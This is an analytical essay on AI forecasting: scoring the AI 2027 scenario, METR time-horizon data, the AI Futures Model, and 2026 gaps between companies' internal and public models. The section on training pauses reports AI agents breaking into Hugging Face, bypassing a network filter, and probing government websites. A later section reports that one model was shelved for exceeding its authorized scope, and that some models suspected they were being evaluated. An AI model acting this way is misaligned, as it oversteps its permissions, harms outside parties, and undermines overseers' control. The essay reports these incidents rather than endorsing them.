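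Better records of internal use would help measure the gap between internal and public models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that companies' private decisions about internal models determine which models they later release and when. California's SB 53 requires AI companies to report to the state on risks from internal models, but the paper warns that unclear boundaries between exempt research and regulated deployment may let some systems escape such rules.

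A company can't hide an acceleration forever by delaying its releases longer and longer. To hide a doubling of the pace, it would have to add six months of delay every year, and after two years its public models would be at least a year old. Its rivals would also have to be too far behind to release anything better, or be equally secretive.

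## December 2025 to August 2026: Scoring the scenario and revising the model

By the start of 2026, nine months after AI 2027 came out, the AI Futures Project could compare the scenario with what had happened. It used the comparison as an extra way to forecast when AI would automate coding. It had also just replaced the two models behind the scenario with a new one, which it revised in April and August.

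### Turning a prediction into a pace

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses each result as a pace of progress. A pace of 100 percent means progress was as fast as the scenario predicted, and 50 percent means it was half as fast.

OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when AI 2027 appeared in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached it in October. The increase took about six months instead of about two, so it happened at roughly a third of the scenario's pace.

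AI 2027 predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5 percent, a gain of 2.5 points, or about a fifth of the predicted 13. Flaws in the benchmark may explain part of the shortfall. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59 percent of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions.

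Other predictions were more accurate. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. Compute grew mostly as expected, though the project's best guess was that no training run had been much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

The time horizon result depends on which prediction is used for comparison. METR's 80 percent horizon grew at 104 percent of the pace of a typical simulation in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. But the project had also published a graph that contained a mistake and showed a steeper curve, and the horizon grew at only 66 percent of that curve's pace.

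The project averaged the results within each category and then across categories, which gave 58 to 66 percent depending on the method, and summarized this as roughly 65 percent. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. These figures are higher because seven of the predictions concern compute. The forecasters preferred the category average because compute is an input, and their uncertainty was mostly about what capabilities a given amount of compute produces. That is a fair reason, and it led them to the lower score, but they were grading their own work, and the choice of method moved the result by up to 26 points.

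### The 17 percent score for uplift

The lowest score, 17 percent, is the hardest to interpret. It measures progress toward the speedup in software research that AI 2027 predicted AI would provide. This project calls that speedup "AI software R&D uplift," which is the same thing as the software progress multiplier.

The project attributes the score mainly to a change in its estimate of the starting point, rather than to AI's help growing at a sixth of the predicted speed. It had come to think that AI helped less in early 2025 than it first believed, so its estimate for the end of 2025 was close to its original estimate for the start of the scenario.

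For example, suppose forecasters estimate that the multiplier is 1.2x in April and predict that it will reach 1.5x by December. They later conclude that it was 1.05x in April and 1.25x in December. The multiplier therefore rose by 0.2, two thirds of the predicted rise of 0.3. But measured from the original April estimate of 1.2x, it rose by only 0.05, a sixth of the predicted rise.

So the score combines an error about the past with an error about growth. Both matter, because a lower multiplier means AI has helped research less so far, but only the error about growth concerns speed. The AI Futures Project conceded in August that the idea of a pace doesn't suit this metric well.

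One reader of the grading post objected that the data could hardly support a score, because almost everything except METR's trial comes from people's impressions of their own productivity. The reader suspected that the project was underestimating uplift. I think the objection to the data is right, but these impressions could also make uplift look too high, since the developers in METR's trial overestimated how much AI helped them.

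### From pace to dates

To turn a pace into a forecast, the project stretches the scenario's calendar. It counts from April 2025, or 2025.25:

new date = 2025.25 + (date in the scenario − 2025.25) ÷ pace

It puts the automation of coding at the start of 2027 and superintelligence at the end of that year. The formula then gives:

| Pace | Coding automated | Superintelligence | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
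| 60% | March 2028 | November 2029 | 20 months |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 | 18 months |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 | 16 months |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 | 13 months |

The results are sensitive to the milestone's date. The scenario's superhuman coder actually arrives in March 2027. At a 75 percent pace, it would arrive in November 2027 rather than August. The project's shortcut seems reasonable for the automated coder, which is a weaker milestone, but the scenario doesn't include the date OpenBrain reached it.

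The last column is much less certain than the others. Its takeoff of 16 months instead of 12 assumes that reality would lag behind the scenario by the same proportion after AI took over the research as before. The 2025 scores can't test this, because people still did most of the research that year. Growth in compute and staff might also slow. When the project used its new model to account for that slowdown, a 65 percent pace gave a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

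In August the project regraded the scenario and put AI progress at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, with 75 percent as Kokotajlo's working figure. It had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the poor SWE-bench result, and the late-2025 compute predictions. It had also begun to estimate the uplift from public and internal models separately. Because of these changes, the rise from 65 percent doesn't show that AI progress sped up by that much.

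The worst miss in August was public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey the project had chosen. Lifland and colleagues suggested that the survey was a poor measure. One LessWrong commenter disagreed, arguing that the team knew an unusual number of people who talk about AI. Another made the more useful point that public attention doesn't affect how fast capabilities improve. Leaving it out would have raised the measured pace of progress and brought the forecast date forward.

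### What the scenario got right and wrong about companies

The project also compared the story's descriptions with events. As AI 2027 predicted, AI agents had struggled to gain wide public use, while coding agents had spread quickly among programmers. OpenAI and Anthropic had both tightened their precautions against biological weapons, in line with the scenario's warning that models could help people make them.

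The project now estimated that the leading American company was zero to two months ahead of its rivals, a smaller lead than the three to nine months AI 2027 gave OpenBrain. The post didn't name the company, and a reader asked which one it was, since different companies led in different skills.

The same reader noticed that the project had not graded the story's claim that OpenBrain would use Agent-1 internally before releasing it to the public. The reader had pictured a delay of at least four months, but thought that by early 2026 customers were getting the best coding agents after about one month. The one-month estimate was partly a guess based on the ten weeks between the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and release dates alone can't show when staff started using a model.

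By mid-2026 the scenario had diverged further from events. In it, China merged its AI projects and made computing power a national priority, but the project saw no sign of this. The project also judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were less secure than it had predicted OpenBrain would be.

### How other forecasters did

Like the AI 2027 team, other forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench. With help from the AI Futures Project, Epoch AI reviewed 421 people's forecasts for 2025 from a survey by the AI Digest, an AI explainer site. Most respondents followed AI closely, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

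| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is an expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (basic computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

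The first, second and fifth starting values include results from OpenAI's o3, which the company announced after the survey had opened. Some respondents had already answered using the earlier, lower figures.

The survey respondents' benchmark forecasts were good overall, and their largest error was underestimating AI. They also underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch calculates that the growth rates many of them assumed would have led to at most $19 billion even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion.

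Respondents could also give ranges that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. The answer fell within 87 percent of the ranges for SWE-bench but only 58 percent of those for revenue, so respondents were much too confident about revenue.

The survey provides little evidence about takeoff, however. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmark scores slightly less accurately than those who expected such machines later, but the difference was well within chance. Two people can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about how soon AI will automate research, because they interpret the scores differently. RE-Bench tasks, for example, have a clear goal and quick feedback, and a research project at an AI company usually has neither.

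### METR's time horizons and the limit of its tasks

The project still treated METR's time horizon as the best single piece of evidence about coding automation. METR revised the measure in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the test from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR also switched testing software, which made little difference.

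The new tasks made recent progress look faster:

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7x |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, to 3 hours 34 minutes. Lowering the earlier estimate and raising the later one makes the trend line steeper. METR had run only 14 of the 33 earlier models on the new tasks, so the long-run figure still uses old results for models from before 2023.

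Changing the test moved the estimated trend by an uncomfortable amount. Anyone extending the trend since 2024 would now expect ten doublings to take about 30 months instead of 36, even though the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend.

The recent pace may not last either. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a post on LessWrong, forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a large part of companies' compute. Companies could expand this kind of training very quickly because they started with so little of it, but from that point it can grow only as fast as their total compute.

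METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that for models up to March 2025, steady doubling fit the data much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity on a fixed date. This is some evidence against AI 2027's assumption that the doublings themselves speed up. It doesn't rule out a later acceleration, and models since 2024 have improved faster than the long-run trend.

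The larger problem was that METR was running out of tasks that models failed. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks both shorter and longer than that. When a model solves nearly every task, the estimate depends on a few long ones. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated how long the rest would take. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 already ranged from 2 hours 50 minutes to over 12 hours.

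METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) called even the enlarged test "nearly saturated". In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had raised recent estimates by up to 20 percent. On May 8 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. From then on the series could show that the best models had passed a certain level, but not how fast they were improving beyond it.

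### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project had released its new model on December 31, 2025. AI 2027 used one method to date the superhuman coder and another to calculate the takeoff that followed. The AI Futures Model simulates both periods with the same equations, in four connected stages:

1. **Coding.** As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of the coding tasks in AI research. The model adds up the work of people and AI agents to get the company's total coding labor.
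2. **Experiments.** Coding labor and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the company can run. Extra coding helps less and less if the supply of chips doesn't keep up.
3. **Research taste.** Better taste makes each experiment more useful. In the model, AI's taste improves with effective compute, first within the range of human researchers and then beyond it.
4. **Software progress.** The resulting research effort raises software efficiency, though each improvement is harder to find than the last. More efficient software raises effective compute, which feeds back into coding and taste.

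Suppose AI makes coding labor 20 times as large while experiment compute stays the same. If the two are weighted equally and the elasticity of substitution is 0.83, one of the values in the earlier table, the company gets about 3.6 times as much out of its experiments. Doubling coding labor to 40 times its original size raises this only to 4.5 times. But if AI also replaces the taste of the company's median researcher with that of its best, and better taste makes the best researcher four times as productive, the gain rises from 3.6 times to about 14 times. This is why the model can produce a fast takeoff from a nearly fixed supply of chips.

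Whether the takeoff keeps accelerating depends on how quickly AI's taste improves compared with how quickly ideas get harder to find. The research growth equation shows this if we hold compute fixed and let only taste raise research effort. If *r*, the returns to research effort, is 1, taste has to become at least twice as valuable with each doubling of software efficiency, or progress slows. If *r* is 2, it only has to become 1.4 times as valuable.

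Two of the model's inputs determine how fast AI's research taste improves. One is how much more the best human researcher's taste is worth than the median researcher's, and the other is how fast AI moves along that scale as effective compute grows. In August, Lifland and Kokotajlo nearly agreed on the first input, but Lifland used 2.3 for the second and Kokotajlo used 3. That difference probably explains part of their disagreement about takeoff speed. In February, Kokotajlo's median time from automated coder to superintelligence was about one year, and Lifland's was about two.

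The new model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. The AI Futures Project attributed much of the difference to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. In the old model, this speedup made full automation arrive considerably sooner. The weak uplift results of 2025 made such a large effect hard to defend.

A more detailed model is also harder to check. The model has 33 parameters, and METR built an alternative with eight, partly because models with many parameters can overfit past data and depend on choices that few readers notice. In its note, METR admired the attempt to represent takeoff in detail and accepted that some complexity is necessary. It mainly objected that the date of the automated coder depended far too much on whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially. The project came to share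 much of this concern and in August added two methods that rely less on that assumption.

### December and January: later dates

The forecasters adjust the model's output using their own judgment. In January 2026, Lifland put the automated coder about a year and a half later than the model did, to allow for mistakes in the model and obstacles it leaves out. But he put TED-AI, which outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks, a year and a half earlier than the model did. He thought the model's takeoff was too slow because it leaves out AI's help with designing and producing chips, and its help to the wider economy. His forecast gap between the two milestones was therefore about three years shorter than the model's.

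The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's past median forecasts for TED-AI. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 from late 2022 until early 2025. In the nine months between the publication of AI 2027 and January 2026, his median moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to the start of 2035.

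Kokotajlo's median forecast moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. Several newspapers, including the Guardian, reported a bigger change. They compared 2027, the year the authors had considered most likely, with a median from the new model. They also attributed the website's default forecast to Kokotajlo, although it used Lifland's inputs.

### April: a faster trend

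Three months later both men moved their forecasts earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives these medians for the automated coder:

| Forecaster | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland had adopted METR's new tasks and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Their median estimates of the current doubling time for AI time horizons fell from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at an 80 percent success rate, from three years of work to one.

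Shortening the doubling time has a larger effect than lowering the required horizon. Starting from an illustrative one-hour horizon, a working year of 2,000 hours is 11 doublings away. These take about 60 months at 5.5 months each, or 44 months at 4 months each. Cutting the requirement from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the faster rate. The real model lets doublings speed up, which makes both effects smaller.

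Evidence from outside the benchmark pointed the same way. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies still expected automated research sooner than the project did, but the project gave their opinions little weight because many others disagreed.

The medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, almost as much as those for the coder. The April update therefore changed the dates far more than the speed of takeoff, although small adjustments made Kokotajlo's forecast of takeoff slightly faster. Subtracting the medians of two uncertain dates doesn't generally give the median time between them, so the gap between two medians can be a misleading measure of takeoff speed. In January, Lifland's medians for the automated coder and TED-AI were almost three years apart, but in February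 his median for the longer period from the automated coder to superintelligence was about two years.

### August: uplift and revenue

By August the project faced a more basic problem with time horizons, because nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The project added two other ways to estimate how capable the coder must be.

The preferred method extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. It assumes that uplift minus one, the part AI adds, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2x, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20x. With those estimates, the part AI adds has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

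Changing one input at a time gives different dates, counting from mid-August 2026:

| Assumption | Time needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4x | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.04x | 44 months | April 2030 |
| Uplift minus one doubles every 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| The coder needs 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |

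The 1.04x figure comes from METR's trial of experienced developers, and Kokotajlo treated it as roughly a lower bound. The 4x figure is the average in an Anthropic staff survey from April 2026.

The survey also influenced the doubling time. An earlier survey had given 1.25x, so AI's contribution seemed to have grown twelvefold in seven months, doubling every two months. The project lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the newer model, Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's long-term trend. It argued that employees' tendency to exaggerate wouldn't matter if it stayed the same, which is true if they always exaggerate AI's contribution by the same factor. But the two surveys differed, since the first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest Claude Code users and the second is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo's longer estimate of 5 months, which he reached partly by deferring to Lifland and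 Greenblatt, seems wiser than the survey figure.

A reader also objected that no amount of uplift proves programmers are unnecessary. If a coder with AI is 50 times as productive but AI alone gets stuck, a company that fires its coders gets nothing done. The full model deals with this by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. The date still depends on how soon AI can do the last few tasks, and today's uplift is weak evidence about that.

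The other new method uses revenue. So far, the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AI Futures Project extended that relationship to the revenue it would expect from a company with an automated coder. It assumed that revenue was growing five- to sevenfold a year, less than Anthropic's recent tenfold growth. The project's readers trusted this method least. One pointed out that competition can hold revenue down however good the models are, and another that some sales were trial projects or deals financed by suppliers.

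All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo saw as some reason for more confidence. I give the agreement little weight because the same few people guessed the inputs for each method, and all three feed into one model of how compute and software grow. The project admits that its members may have unconsciously favored their existing views, and that Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before choosing his inputs.

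In August the medians moved only slightly earlier, and the question changed too. The project now forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as was technically feasible, so a government pause would no longer count against the forecast. Its earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but the forecasters had hardly thought about them, and some had assumed there would be none.

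Takeoff in the model became somewhat slower. Previously a company could benefit from a better algorithm as soon as it found one, but now it had to train a new AI with the algorithm first. This made very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland partly offset the change by raising his estimates for research taste, after early results from P-Zero Research, which were not yet public, suggested that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers.

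Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, adjusted both the fastest and the slowest of the model's takeoffs. He gave a 25 percent chance that unforeseen steps would stop AI from getting from automated coder to TED-AI in less than six months. He also capped many of the longest simulated takeoffs at two, five or ten years, because the model still didn't include AI help with chip production. Kokotajlo and Lifland also forecast faster takeoffs than the model's.

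Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts remained about as far apart as before. A reader observed that Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was now less than two and a half years away, and asked which milestones would settle the disagreement. Lifland agreed that the lack of convergence was somewhat concerning, but didn't name any milestones.

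## 2026: Companies hold back their strongest models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the public. The model could find unknown flaws in nearly all important software and turn them into working attacks. Anthropic gave it only to selected technology and security companies, in a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair the flaws first. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos*, GPT-2 was the only earlier model to start out with no public release.

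That holds only for announced models. The Indian Express reported that METR later learned of a 2022 model that Anthropic had never released. By autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had several unreleased models that outsiders knew something about.

### The release histories

Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview before April. A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks the start of internal access separately from the announcement, and METR tested an early version in March. The public got a model of this class on June 9, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 (Bonifacic, *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*, 2026). Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, but with more safeguards.

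The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, on national security grounds, to keep foreign nationals from using either model. The order blocked both models within days of their launch, and the restrictions ended a few weeks later, according to tv3.lt's *Nauji „Anthropic“ DI modeliai*.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the public faster. On August 7 the company said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber ability in its safety policy, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). It confirmed the rating on September 1 and began the release two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Only a small group of testers can use its full abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026).

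The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October. OpenAI shelved it because it did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on November 17, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). GPT-6.2 may be a corrected GPT-6.1 or a separately trained model.

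OpenAI also has an unreleased mathematics model, which outsiders know only through its results. In September the company claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On October 6, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), it published 722 manuscripts by the same model, many with proofs that a computer can check.

The last three cases come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which calls them Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi interprets both as variants of Model 3 and says an "internal model" in their system card is presumably Model 4. Models 2 and 4 have no known release.

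| Model | First evidence of it inside the company | Restricted access | Public release | Stated reason for the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 or earlier | April 7, Project Glasswing | Fable 5, of the same class, on June 9 | Attacks on software |
| GPT-6 Astra | August 7 or earlier | Full cyber abilities for a few testers | From September 3, with cyber limits | Attacks on software |
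| GPT-6.1 Astra | September or earlier | None known | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 | Exceeded its authorized scope in tests |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | September or earlier | None known | None known | None known |
| Model 2 | Training completed in July | None known | None known | None known |
| Model 3 | Training completed in August–September | Previews for partners | Variant released as Fable 5.2 on November 9 | Cyber and biology risks, for Mythos 5.2 |
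| Model 4 | Training completed in September–October | None known | None known | None known |

The Model 3 that METR tested was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released. thezvi finds it plausible that Anthropic weakened the model on purpose to keep it below a threshold in its safety policy. Ordinary changes late in training could also explain the difference, and there is no direct evidence of a motive. Whatever the reason, Anthropic's researchers had a version that was better at their own work than the one customers got.

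A shortage of chips may also have kept Mythos Preview from the public. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* reports that three days before the announcement, Anthropic had stopped subscribers from using Claude through outside agent software. Its website had been down for about 27 hours (1.27 percent) of the previous 90 days. This evidence is circumstantial, but the launch of Fable 5 is also consistent with a shortage. Subscribers could use that model without extra charge only until June 22, and heavy demand might have ended their access after that.

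### Pauses in training

OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their training in 2026. In July, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then suspended for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it said it had kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

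In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause that covered the remaining training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. An agent in a training run had bypassed a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

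Shelving a release widens the internal–public gap, while pausing training narrows it. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders lost a model that its own researchers could in principle still use. The September pause presumably took away some of the help those researchers had been getting, since an AI agent without tools can't run code or experiments. GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than eight weeks later, but that doesn't show when training resumed, because OpenAI may have trained most of the model before the pause.

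### Four kinds of gap

These cases involve different kinds of gap, so a forecaster who treats them all as "unreleased models" will misjudge the size of the companies' advantage.

Some models are available to no one outside the company except evaluators. As far as anyone knows, this is true of Models 2 and 4, GPT-6.1 Astra and the mathematics model. Only the company gets such a model's help with research, and outsiders may not know that the model exists. Some cases are borderline. On the day Fable 5.2 came out, the start-up Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of an open conjecture about quantum computing, obtained with a "non-public Anthropic model". denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше* reports that Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied that the model was Fable 5.2.

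Companies release other models only to selected partners, as happened with Mythos Preview in April. Partners can use such a model for their own work and report what it does, so the public knows roughly how capable it is. But most customers can't use the model, and independent researchers can't check the company's claims about it.

The public may also get the same model with more safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two as one model, with Mythos 5.1 reserved for trusted users. In June, Fable 5 had filters for requests about biology, cyberattacks and the development of frontier AI models. About 5 percent of ordinary requests triggered the filters and were answered by the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead, thezvi reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The rate varies widely between users. Someone who writes business software may never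 notice the filters, while a biologist may get Opus 4.8 most of the time.

The filter on AI development matters most for takeoff. In earlier arguments about secrecy, a company had to choose between selling a model and keeping rivals from using it for research. With a working filter, it can do both, so sales pay for more chips while rivals can't freely use the model to build their own.

Finally, a company can run the same model with far more compute than ordinary users can. Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, put this advantage at something like 10,000 times, but he gave no calculation, so the figure is best read as a loose way of saying "enormous". In one large experiment, an Anthropic engineer had Fable 5.2 write an operating system, and the model coordinated more than 1,000 copies working around the clock for eight days, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos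 models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

If 1,000 copies had run the whole time, each writing 20 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, the output alone would have cost a customer about $550,000 at the public price of $40 per million output tokens. A large corporation could afford that, so it could close much of this gap by spending more. The gap remains for university researchers, and an index that compares models on the same tests at similar cost doesn't measure it.

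### How large the gaps were

The published dates allow rough estimates for most of the cases. The points are on Anthropic's AECI, which includes private benchmarks and isn't directly comparable to the public index.

| Model | Time until the public had a comparable model | Lead in capability |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2 to 3.3 months | About 8 points over Claude Opus 4.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | At least 4 weeks | No reliable estimate |
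| GPT-6.1 Astra | At least 7 weeks, if GPT-6.2 Astra is as good | No reliable estimate |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Unknown | No reliable estimate |
| Model 2 | 3.3 to 4.3 months, if Fable 5.2 is as good | No reliable estimate |
| Model 3 | 1.3 to 3.3 months | Nearly 5 points over Mythos 5.1 |
| Model 4 | Not yet released on November 9 | Small lead over Mythos 5.2, if any |

For Mythos Preview, the shorter time runs from its announcement to Fable 5, and the longer one starts at the beginning of March. Staff may have had the model before March, and the Commerce Department's order reopened the gap for some weeks in June. The times for Models 2 and 3 start at the end of training, so averaging them with the others would mix different starting points.

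The 8-point lead comes from reading the chart in Anthropic's system card, which shows Mythos Preview at about 161 and Opus 4.6 at about 153. At the earlier pace of about 15 points a year, 8 points is a little over six months of progress. The public waited two or three months for a model about six months ahead of the old trend. Nine days after the announcement, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which was on that trend and probably cut the lead by about 3 points.

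Model 3's lead of nearly 5 points comes from thezvi's comparison of Mythos 5.2 with Mythos 5.1, which came out in early September. That lead is about four months of progress at the old pace, or two months if the pace had doubled. The lead over public models shrank somewhat on September 22, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The version of Model 3 that staff used may have scored differently from the released one.

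The figures above compare Anthropic's models only with each other. Mythos Preview was well ahead of public models in coding but only slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in contest mathematics. On SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, it scored 77.8 percent, against 57.7 for GPT-5.4 and 53.4 for Opus 4.6. On the problems of a 2026 mathematics olympiad, it scored 97.6 percent, against 95.2 for GPT-5.4 and 42.3 for Opus 4.6.

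The same was true in November on FrontierSWE v2, another coding test. Fable 5.2 scored 69.9 percent, compared with 56.3 for Fable 5.1 and 65.5 for GPT-6 Astra, which was already public. Fable 5.2 was almost 14 percentage points ahead of Anthropic's own earlier model but only about 4 ahead of the best public model in the comparison. Competition kept the gap between internal and public models small, even when one company's internal model was far ahead of its own products. The companies reported all of these scores themselves.

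### The comparison with AI 2027

In April, thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3* relayed Dan Schwarz's remark that AI 2027 had the timeline roughly right and many of its details remarkably close. The story anticipated cyber risk as the main public reason for withholding a model. Anthropic and OpenAI cited it when they restricted Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, as the story's OpenBrain did with Agent-2.

Withholding began earlier than in the story and at a lower level of research ability. In the story, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself in January 2027, nine months after the real announcement of Mythos Preview. Agent-2's threefold software speedup doubles the overall pace of progress. Benzinga (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic still thought AI had not doubled the speed of its research. AI's cyber skills had become dangerous before its research skills reached the level in the story.

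In AI 2027, OpenBrain's real motive for withholding Agent-2 is to use it for its own research, and it sells nothing better than versions of Agent-1 until July 2027. Anthropic also used its strongest models for its own research, but it sold a Mythos-class model within about two months of announcing Mythos Preview. Its filter on AI development shows that it had the same motive as OpenBrain, or at least didn't want to help its rivals, but the filter let it act on that motive and still sell the model.

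In the story, too, only about 250 people know the secret. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR recorded when unreleased models became available to most Anthropic employees. A model that most of a large company uses can speed up much more work than one limited to a small team, but it's harder to keep secret.

OpenAI said it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's own behavior, and a government order interrupted access to Fable 5. OpenBrain's reasons for holding back Agent-2 include neither the model's behavior nor a government order.

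### What outsiders can learn about internal models

The public learned little of this through disclosure laws. California's SB 53 requires companies to send the state reports on internal models, but these are exempt from its public records law, so officials can learn about a model without the public hearing of it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, April 2026), too late to cover any of these cases.

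System cards, the long reports companies publish about new models, contain much more. Anthropic published one for Mythos Preview even though most people couldn't use the model, and the card for Mythos 5.2 includes a score for a model that was still unreleased. But the company decides when to publish, and the tests are getting harder to interpret. Anthropic found that the 5.2 models suspected more often than any of its other recent models that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in real use.

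Anthropic also publishes risk reports that cover its internal use of AI, but outside reviews of them have come late. METR (2026) reviewed the February report in May and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that neither the report nor the review applies to Mythos Preview, which partners had already had access to for a month.

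The August report covered models as of July 15. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, almost four months after the July cutoff, and in the meantime Anthropic had finished training at least Models 3 and 4.

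The public version of the August report also sounded more certain than the private one. Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that Anthropic privately gave METR a central estimate just below a doubling and added that more than a doubling seemed plausible. Both versions were consistent with the same evidence, but only METR's readers could learn, three months later, how close Anthropic thought it was to a doubling.

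The system card for Mythos 5.2 said that internal use of the model didn't double the pace of progress. A day after its release, Anthropic updated the prospectus for its planned share sale to say that it had met the research threshold in its safety policy, because of the progress it expected from future models. The system card had not disclosed this. The prospectus also warns investors that the company may notice an acceleration only after it has happened, in which case the public would also learn of it late.

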